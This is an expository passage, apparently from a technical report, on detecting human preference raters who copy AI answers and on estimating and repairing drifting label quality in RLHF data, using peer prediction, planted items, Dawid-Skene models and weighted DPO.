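Raising π from 75% to 90% cuts the honest score to 0.065, and detecting a copier then takes about 560 pairs. People and the AI system are hard to tell apart when they nearly always give the same answer.

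### Assumptions and tests on real labels

The method assumes that items are similar enough to compare and that an honest rater's judgments are correlated with the AI's answers only because both depend on the right answer. The second assumption is doubtful for preference labels because, for example, an honest rater and an AI may both favour long responses.

To protect against every form of cheating, the method also requires that the labels cheaters copy have almost no remaining relationship with the truth or with one another once the developer has grouped the items by its own AI labels. A weaker condition is enough to catch raters who copy or guess on some items and judge the rest honestly. Within the groups, two honest labels must be more closely related than two AI labels, or than an AI label and an honest one.

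Zhang, Pang and colleagues checked both conditions on two datasets. One has 3,459 social media comments that people marked as hateful, offensive or toxic. The other has 10,461 comparisons of language-model responses, each judged by two ordinary raters and two experts. The researchers ran each of five models, all now old, several times to imitate the developer and the cheaters.

The stronger condition failed on both datasets. The weaker one generally held when the developer and the cheaters used the same model. The exception was GPT-4 on the preference data, where two sets of GPT-4 labels were more closely related than two people's labels, even after grouping by a third set (0.256 against 0.225 on the paper's measure).

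This can happen because a model doesn't always give the same answer twice. For example, in the group where the developer's run picked A, the model might always pick A for half the pairs and pick A only half the time for the rest. Two copiers using separate runs would then score 0.125 with each other, almost as much as two honest raters in the earlier example. A developer could reduce the problem by running the model several times and grouping pairs by how often it picks A.

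To measure detection, Zhang, Pang and colleagues replaced up to 20% of the raters with simulated AI copiers, and others with raters who guessed or mostly gave the most common label. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen original rater scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The worst tenth of trials fell below the figure in brackets. The method in the middle column estimates each rater's error rates from everyone's labels.

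| Model copied, on preference data | Simple agreement | Estimated error rates | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 (0.40) | 0.68 (0.41) | 0.85 (0.77) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.88 (0.67) | 0.96 (0.91) | 0.91 (0.83) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.86 (0.66) | 0.94 (0.87) | 0.93 (0.88) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.80 (0.58) | 0.92 (0.85) | 0.92 (0.86) |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.85 (0.68) | 0.97 (0.94) | 0.93 (0.88) |

On preference data, the new method was clearly better only at detecting choices copied from GPT-4, the strongest model tested. The weaker models probably disagreed with people often enough that raters who copied them looked like poor raters. The GPT-4 row is the most relevant because today's raters have access to much better models, but nobody appears to have tested whether the method still reaches 0.85 with those models. Some of the original raters may also have cheated, and the test counts them as honest.

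The developer doesn't need AI labels for every item. AI labels for half of them were enough to beat an ordinary peer-prediction score in all but one of the combinations tested, and labels for a fifth were sometimes enough.

### Raters who mix judgments or use another model

The method handles a rater who copies on a random half of the items, because their score falls by about half. It can't reliably identify someone who combines their own judgment with the AI's on the same item. Suppose a rater copies the AI system when it picks B and uses their own judgment when it picks A. If the two groups of items are the same size and otherwise alike, and the peers are honest and 80% accurate, the rater scores 0.0675. An honest rater who is 65% accurate would get the same score.

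Blending their own judgment with the AI's answer can even raise raters' scores. Zhang, Pang and colleagues constructed a case in which two raters answer "no" only if both their own judgment and the AI's answer are "no". With one choice of numbers, they score 0.32 together, compared with 0.28 for honest answers. The case is artificial, but it proves that the method can't guarantee honest raters the highest scores. The researchers conclude that catching such strategies may require checking many answers against the truth.

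Raters can also defeat the method by copying a different model from the developer's. In the worked example, a rater who copied a second model that is 80% accurate and makes independent errors would score 0.135, the same as an honest rater. Real models share many errors, so the copier would usually score less. Zhang, Pang and colleagues suggest calculating a separate score for each model that raters might be using and taking the lowest. This worked well in simulations where cheaters used one of two models and the developer had labels from both. However, the more models the developer checks, the more likely an honest rater is to get one low score by chance.

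The paper argues that cheaters who each use a different model are less of a concern because their labels look like outliers. That may have been true of the models it tested, but leading models now often agree with one another.

### Tracking the average score by batch

A drop in the pool's average score could serve as a warning sign even when individual scores are too noisy. No published study appears to have tried this proposal on RLHF data. If a share c of raters copy the developer's AI labels exactly, only pairs of honest raters add to the average, which falls to 0.135 × (1 − c)² in the worked example.

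| Raters | Agreement | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| All honest, 80% accurate | 68.0% | 0.135 |
| 10% copy | 67.8% | 0.109 |
| 20% copy | 68.3% | 0.086 |
| 30% copy | 69.6% | 0.066 |
| All honest, 75% accurate | 62.5% | 0.094 |

A falling score suggests copying if agreement stays steady, and less careful work if agreement also falls. With a well-established baseline, detecting that 20% of raters are copying would take roughly 550 pairs with two labels each, and detecting 10% would take nearly 2,000.

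The developer would need to keep the AI labels and the mix of items constant, for example by using the fixed reference set. Otherwise, switching to a better AI system would lower the average even if the raters hadn't changed. The developer could then run a change-point detector on the score. An alarm would be a reason to examine the batch more closely, not to accuse the lowest scorers.

### Items that the AI gets wrong

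A more direct test is to give raters pairs on which popular AI systems choose the worse response. Suppose a careful rater gets 80% of these right and a copier 10%. On ten such pairs, the careful rater would get fewer than five right only about once in 160 tries, while the copier almost always would. This test needs far fewer items than the peer comparison, but suitable pairs are hard to find and may stop working when a new model comes out. Each pair also needs an answer that experts can defend, so the test can't cover matters of taste.

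Such items can also give raters a reason not to copy. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) consider raters who weigh pay against effort and can submit an AI system's answer without checking it. Suppose careful checking catches 80% of the AI's errors and takes effort that a rater values at $20 per 100 labels. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, checking produces four more correct labels, so it is worthwhile only if the rater earns at least $5 per correct label. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, that payment must be at least $25, and the developer pays it on nearly every label.

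Yin and colleagues proved that, to keep raters making an effort, any payment based only on accuracy or agreement must grow without limit as the AI improves. They propose a bonus for correct answers on planted items where the AI is known to be wrong. If five of every 100 items are planted and a careful rater gets four of them right, a $5 bonus for each covers the $20 of effort, however accurate the AI is on the other items.

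A developer that supplies the AI suggestions can easily plant errors in them. If raters secretly use their own chatbots, the developer has to find items that those chatbots get wrong, and Yin and colleagues warn that adding such items may make the dataset less representative.

### Wrongful accusations

Mistakes in this kind of enforcement can affect many people. In June 2025, Business Insider reported on internal documents that Scale AI had left publicly accessible, including a list of nearly 1,000 contractors the company had mistakenly banned. It isn't clear how many of them Scale AI had suspected of using AI, or how many other bans were correct, so the list doesn't give an error rate for AI detection.

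When few raters cheat, a large share of a check's flags can be wrong even if its error rate is low. Gordon reports that Prolific's check for chatbot use wrongly flags 0.6% of honest participants and that 98.7% of its flags are correct. The second figure depends on what share of people in the test used AI. If 5% of a pool uses AI and the check catches all of them, about one flag in ten is wrong. If only 1% uses AI, more than a third are wrong. Prolific tells participants that a flagged submission may go to the researcher for review, so whether an honest participant is cleared may depend on how carefully the researcher checks.

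Prolific also reports that its separate check for AI agents made no mistakes on 125 agent runs or on the people it tested. With a sample of about 125 people, the check could still wrongly flag as many as 2.4% of people, or 240 in a workforce of 10,000. The people in the test also had the highest approval ratings on the platform, so they may not be typical. In *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify Prolific's results because the company hasn't given them access to the tool. He also pointed to the company's financial stake.

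The peer-prediction score is much too weak to justify a ban by itself. If scores follow bell curves of equal width and the detection figure is 0.85, a threshold that flags 5% of honest raters catches about 43% of copiers. Among 1,000 raters of whom 100 copy, it would flag about 43 copiers and 45 honest raters. Some of those honest raters may have had harder items or share the AI's taste.

Researchers already penalise workers on uncertain evidence. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 researchers had noticed AI-written answers. Of these, 17 rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers and seven withheld payment. Only five had used an automated detector.

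A developer could instead give everyone it flags the ten pairs that AI systems get wrong. If the two tests were independent, the developer could expect fewer than one of the 45 honest raters to fail, along with nearly all the copiers. They aren't fully independent, because an honest rater who shares the AI's misconceptions could fail both. Before banning anyone, the developer could therefore ask the rater to judge some new pairs in a supervised session and explain the choices. Reviewers on some OpenAI projects are told not to reveal what made them suspicious, which makes it harder for copiers to evade detection but also harder for innocent raters to defend themselves.

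## Estimating reliability as it changes, and repairing the data

After an alarm, a developer knows that labels have probably got worse, but not which ones to distrust. If several people have judged the same pairs, statistical models can estimate how reliable each rater is without any trusted answers, and some let reliability change over time. None can detect a change that all the raters share, so repairs often require new labels.

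### Inferring answers and error rates together

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked on patient records, where several observers may describe the same patient differently and nobody knows who is right. If the true answers were known, it would be easy to count each observer's errors. If the error rates were known, it would be easy to weigh the observers' opinions and find the likely answers. The Dawid-Skene model starts with a guess and alternates between the two:

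1. Guess the right answer to each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy from how often they match those answers.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving accurate raters more weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle. An answer that is 60% likely to be right counts as 0.6 of a right answer.

Suppose three raters each judge the same 100 pairs of responses. All three agree on 40 pairs. Rater 1 is outvoted on 10 pairs, rater 2 on 10 and rater 3 on 40. Measured against the majority, raters 1 and 2 are 90% accurate and rater 3 is 60% accurate.

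Step 3 multiplies the odds of each rater's chosen answer by a / (1 − a), where a is that rater's accuracy. This factor is 9 for raters 1 and 2, and 1.5 for rater 3. When raters 2 and 3 outvote rater 1, the odds that the majority is right are 9 × 1.5 / 9 = 1.5, which is a probability of 60%.

| Outvoted rater | Pairs | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 99% |
| Rater 1 | 10 | 60% |
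| Rater 2 | 10 | 60% |
| Rater 3 | 40 | 98% |

Repeating step 2 with these probabilities lowers rater 3's estimated accuracy from 60% to 52%, and further repetitions soon bring it to 50%, which means rater 3 is guessing. The majority vote hid this because a guesser often casts the deciding vote and then counts as right.

The full model estimates a table of error rates for each rater, with one row for each true answer. The table can show patterns such as a rater calling too many pairs a tie. The model needs more than one rater to label the same pairs, because a single label per pair leaves nothing to compare, and with only two raters there is no way to tell which of them is wrong. A developer that collects mostly single labels can apply it only to a shared sample, such as the questions that OpenAI's summarisation raters had in common. On matters of taste, the "true answer" is the view that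 best fits the raters' choices, so someone with unusual taste will look inaccurate.

### Letting the error rates move

The basic model assumes that each rater's error rates never change. If a rater was 90% accurate for three months and 70% accurate for the next three, the model would estimate their accuracy at about 80%, giving too little weight to the early labels and too much to the late ones. Accuracy can change because of practice, turnover or changes in the material, and *A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification* (2016) notes that raters can also become less accurate because their knowledge of current events goes out of date.

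Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider (2010), in *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy*, tracked changing accuracy with a particle filter. The filter keeps many guesses about a rater's current accuracy, gives more weight to those that fit the latest labels, and shifts them slightly at random in case the accuracy has changed. They also used the estimates to choose which raters to ask next. The filter tracked raters' true accuracy quite well without trusted answers, but Jung, Park and Lease (2014), in *Predicting Next Label Quality*, point out that the tests used only simulated raters.

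Jung and colleagues proposed a more general formula for how a rater changes:

xₜ = c + φxₜ₋₁ + random noise, where P(correct) = sigmoid(xₜ)

With c = 0 and φ = 1, this is the random walk that Donmez and colleagues used. A decline then has no tendency to reverse, which suits a lasting change of standard. If φ is between 0 and 1, accuracy tends to return to a normal level, which suits a lapse of attention. With c = 0.2 and φ = 0.9, for example, that level is 88%, and a rater who has slipped to 50% is expected to recover to about 79% ten items later.

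On real judgments of whether web pages were relevant to a search, the formula predicted workers' next answers better than their running accuracy did for all but seven workers. Running accuracy is easy to beat because it reacts slowly, so an average over recent items would have been a fairer comparison. The formula also requires knowing which past answers were correct, so a developer could use it only on items with known answers.

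*Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers* (Simpson, Roberts and colleagues, 2012) models a rater's whole table of error rates as changing over time. The method goes forward through the rater's work and then backward, using later items to revise earlier estimates. This is useful for repairing data because four errors in ten items could be a brief lapse or the start of a decline, and the next hundred items will usually show which.

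The method was applied to volunteers who looked for exploding stars in telescope images. Many drifted steadily in one direction. One who classified more than 20,000 images gradually stopped using the highest score, and another changed sharply and then returned to roughly the earlier pattern. Some of the smaller changes may only reflect variation in how difficult the images were.

### Why shared drift stays hidden

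All these models estimate reliability from agreement between raters unless someone supplies trusted answers. Suppose five raters are each 90% accurate, with independent errors. Four of them then start to favour long responses and, on the 20% of pairs where the longer response is worse, choose it 90% of the time. Their true accuracy falls to 74% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). But any two of these four still agree on 82% of pairs, and the model still estimates that they are 90% accurate.

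The fifth rater, who hasn't changed, now disagrees with the others on most of the affected pairs, so the model estimates this rater's accuracy at 74%. It has swapped this rater's accuracy with that of the others, and a developer who removed the rater with the lowest estimate would remove the only one still applying the original standard.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they estimate the accuracy of diagnostic tests without a definitive result to compare them with. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* reports that a model that assumes independent errors would overestimate accuracy if the tests' errors were positively correlated, although it found no convincing evidence of correlation in its own data. More complex models allow for correlated errors, but *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic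 latent class models* notes that the analyst has to know which tests are affected.

Known-answer items, which have trusted labels, provide the missing reference. In the example, the four raters would score 74% on these items, while the model estimated their accuracy at 90%. About 30 answers would be enough to detect a gap that large, provided that the worse response was the longer one in a fifth of the items. Comparing the two figures is better than adding the trusted answers to the model to get a single estimate, because the far more numerous ordinary pairs would outweigh the trusted answers.

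### Six months of labels from a commercial platform

Most public datasets for testing these models have no timestamps. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) released one with timestamps in *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms*. It contains about six million answers to a million questions, collected from 2,413 workers over roughly six months on a platform run by the Chinese company NetEase. A typical question asks which of three gestures differs most from the others. The platform publishes questions in sets of one type, and workers usually finish a set within a short period, such as a day.

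A worker's accuracy on some sets differed from their overall accuracy by more than 50 percentage points, such as 40% on one set against 92% overall. A single accuracy figure per worker therefore seems inadequate, but not every such gap is a change over time. The sets need different skills, and someone who answers only a few questions in a set can score far from their average by chance.

A better test is to estimate reliability separately for each set and see whether accuracy improves. It did for nine of the ten methods more complex than a majority vote, though usually only slightly. The Dawid-Skene model improved from 94.8% to 95.2%, and the best method from 95.3% to 96.7%. Estimating reliability separately for each type of question helped the best method by only 0.1 points and made Dawid-Skene slightly worse. Most of the gain must therefore come from something more specific than question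 type, possibly the date or some peculiarity of each set.

The dataset probably understates how bad a set can get, because Wang and colleagues included only sets that had passed a manual quality inspection. The trusted answers also aren't fully independent of the workers, because they came partly from algorithms applied to the workers' labels, with expert supervisors involved.

### Deferring to an expert whose accuracy drifts

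Estimates of current reliability can also determine who judges the next item. In *learning to defer*, an AI system either answers a question itself or passes it to a human expert, depending on which is more likely to be right. Earlier systems usually treated the expert's accuracy as constant, but Mou and colleagues built one that allows for changes in that accuracy over time.

The system uses the item and whether the expert's most recent checked answer was correct. It gets a new result only when it passes an item to the expert. Otherwise it keeps using the last one, so a system that rarely defers may not detect that a tired expert has recovered.

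The main test used simulated experts whose accuracy followed the curves of three real CIFAR-10H workers over 50 steps. The new system raised the combined accuracy of human and machine by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points compared with a system that ignored time. Replaying the workers' real answers gave similar gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last was too small to distinguish from zero. The new system also did better in tests with simulated experts on chest X-rays and hateful tweets. For the X-rays, the researchers exaggerated the drift to make the methods easier to tell apart.

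Most of the gain came from knowing in advance when each expert would get worse. The system had trained on the same accuracy curves, and withholding all feedback about the expert's answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but it still added at most 0.58 points for the worker whose accuracy had fallen most sharply. The results therefore support planning around a known daily pattern more than reacting to a new decline.

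Applying this to preference labels would be difficult because most comparisons have no correct answer to check against. Every item the machine kept would also have a machine-made label, which the developer would have to record as such. A simpler use of the same idea is to give raters the hardest comparisons at the times of day when they do best on known-answer items.

### After an alarm

The first step is to estimate when the decline began. A CUSUM gives only a rough date, so a developer can calculate how well each possible date explains the known-answer results and treat a date as plausible if it is at least a seventh as likely as the best one. Holding back all labels since the earliest plausible date will exclude some good ones, but the developer can restore those later. Deleting all the held-back labels would also remove the evidence needed to find out what went wrong.

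The next step is to relabel a random sample of pairs from before and after that date. The relabelers should follow the original instructions, do well on trusted items, and not see the first label or its date. Raters who have drifted would repeat their new choices.

If the relabellers and the original raters are both 80% accurate, their labels will match on 68% of pairs. If the original raters' accuracy then falls to 70%, the match rate will fall to 62%. Detecting that difference takes about 780 pairs from each period, or 1,560 new labels, which cost $780 at $0.50 each. If the match rate hasn't changed, the alarm may have been false.

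The developer can then train one reward model on all the labels and another without the suspect ones, and compare them on the relabelled pairs. If the second model does better, the suspect labels were making the first model worse. Testing on the original labels from the suspect batches would favour the first model.

A reward model trained without the suspect batches may do worse even if their labels are bad. Those batches contain the newest responses, and a model trained without them may judge such responses poorly, as happened in Meta's social chat project. To separate the effect of bad labels from the effect of removing those responses, the developer can train two models on exactly the same pairs, one with the original labels and one with the new ones. This requires relabelling far more than a few hundred pairs, since so few labels would hardly change a reward model. No published study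 appears to have tested this procedure on RLHF data.

### Relabelling, downweighting or correcting the loss

Relabelling everything is expensive, since 100,000 new labels at $0.50 each cost $50,000. The alternatives reuse the old labels but work only if the errors are random.

If random errors rise from 20% to 30%, a later label carries (0.4 / 0.6)², or 44%, as much information about a close pair as an earlier one. Discarding 100,000 later labels then loses as much of this information as discarding 44,000 earlier ones. It is better to keep the later labels at about two-thirds (0.4 / 0.6) of the normal weight.

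Downweighting helps much less with errors that favour one kind of response. In the earlier example of skimming raters, a short response that should win 60% of comparisons won only 48%. If half the labels come from the period of skimming, the short response wins 54% overall. Giving those labels two-thirds of the normal weight raises this to 55.2%. Getting within one point of 60% would require cutting their weight to 9% of normal, which is close to discarding them.

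A *noise-corrected loss* builds the error rate into training. If a share e of labels is flipped at random, the reward model can fit

P(label favours A) = e + (1 − 2e) × sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

If 68% of labels favour A and the developer knows e is 20%, the correction recovers the true preference of 80% and a lead of 1.39 points. But if the developer wrongly assumes e is 30%, the estimate rises to 95% and the lead more than doubles to 2.94. The correction also assumes that flips are equally likely in both directions. If raters have started to choose by length, it will count their preference for long responses as part of the true preference and exaggerate it.

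Having reliable people relabel the data doesn't require knowing the error rate or its direction. A developer with a limited budget could relabel the kind of pair the first sample showed to be affected and downweight the rest.

### Weighting labels by estimated reliability

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest multiplying each rater's contribution to the reward model's loss by a reliability score, based on how consistently the rater answers repeated, reworded and reordered questions. This would reduce the influence of raters who guess, but not of a rater whose standard has drifted and who now applies the new one consistently.

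In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) tested a method that uses the Dawid-Skene model to infer the preferred response in each pair and drops the pairs classified as ties. The method then trains the language model on the remaining pairs with DPO, giving more weight to those on which reliable raters agree.

In the formula's basic form, even the most disputed pair counts more than half as much as a unanimous one. An even split gets a weight of 0.50, a 4–1 vote among equally reliable raters gets 0.64, and a unanimous vote gets 0.88.

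Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, on MultiPref and tested it on two benchmarks that use AI judges.

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Weighting only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Dawid-Skene labels only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Both | 38.3% | 46.6% |
| Ordinary DPO without the least confident labels | 36.1% | 45.2% |

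Most of the improvement came from the inferred labels, and weighting alone gave almost none. Part of the gain from the inferred labels may come from removing doubtful pairs, since the Dawid-Skene model classified 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under simple voting. Removing the labels that raters were least sure of gave about half of the full method's gain on Arena-Hard, but much less on AlpacaEval 2. The full method didn't always help. With a stronger starting model, Qwen2.5 7B, the Arena-Hard score after DPO on MultiPref fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

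The method gives each rater one reliability score for the whole dataset, so it averages over any decline. A developer could estimate a separate score for each batch, as Wang and colleagues did for each set of questions, but only if enough raters judged the same pairs in every batch. Scores based on few labels are also unreliable. Huang and colleagues found that the raters with the lowest scores in MultiPref were mostly people who had labelled very few pairs.

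### When recent labels should count for more

Weighting by date is simpler because it needs no overlap between raters. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, present non-stationary DPO, which multiplies the loss on a label from time t by

γ^(T − t − 1)

T is the current time step and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a label loses half its weight about every 14 time steps. The method is meant for cases where people's preferences really change and old labels describe what they used to want.

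To test non-stationary DPO, Son and colleagues labelled the older part of a dataset with one reward model and the newer part with another, then measured how well the trained language model matched the newer preferences. When most preferences had changed and the change was recent, non-stationary DPO was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than ordinary DPO. The two methods did equally well when nothing had changed. In some of these tests, the researchers chose γ using the known date of the change, but a developer would have to estimate that date first.

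These tests were designed so that the newer labels were correct. If the newer labels are instead degraded, the same weighting makes the results worse. Suppose raters read carefully for the first 80 of 100 equal batches and prefer the short response 60% of the time, then skim the last 20, which lowers this to 48%.

| Weighting | Weight on the last 20 batches | Preference for the short response |
|---|---|---|
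| All labels equal | 20% | 57.6% |
| γ = 0.95 | 65% | 52.3% |
| γ = 0.9 | 88% | 49.5% |

With γ = 0.9, a fault in a fifth of the labels reverses the preference. If people's taste had really changed to 48%, the same row would be the closest to the truth. The labels are identical in both cases, so a developer can't choose γ from them alone. Having new recruits judge the old pairs can help the developer decide.

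When recent labels have degraded, giving older labels more weight isn't a good general repair. Raters may have made the older labels more carefully, but they were comparing responses from earlier versions of the model.
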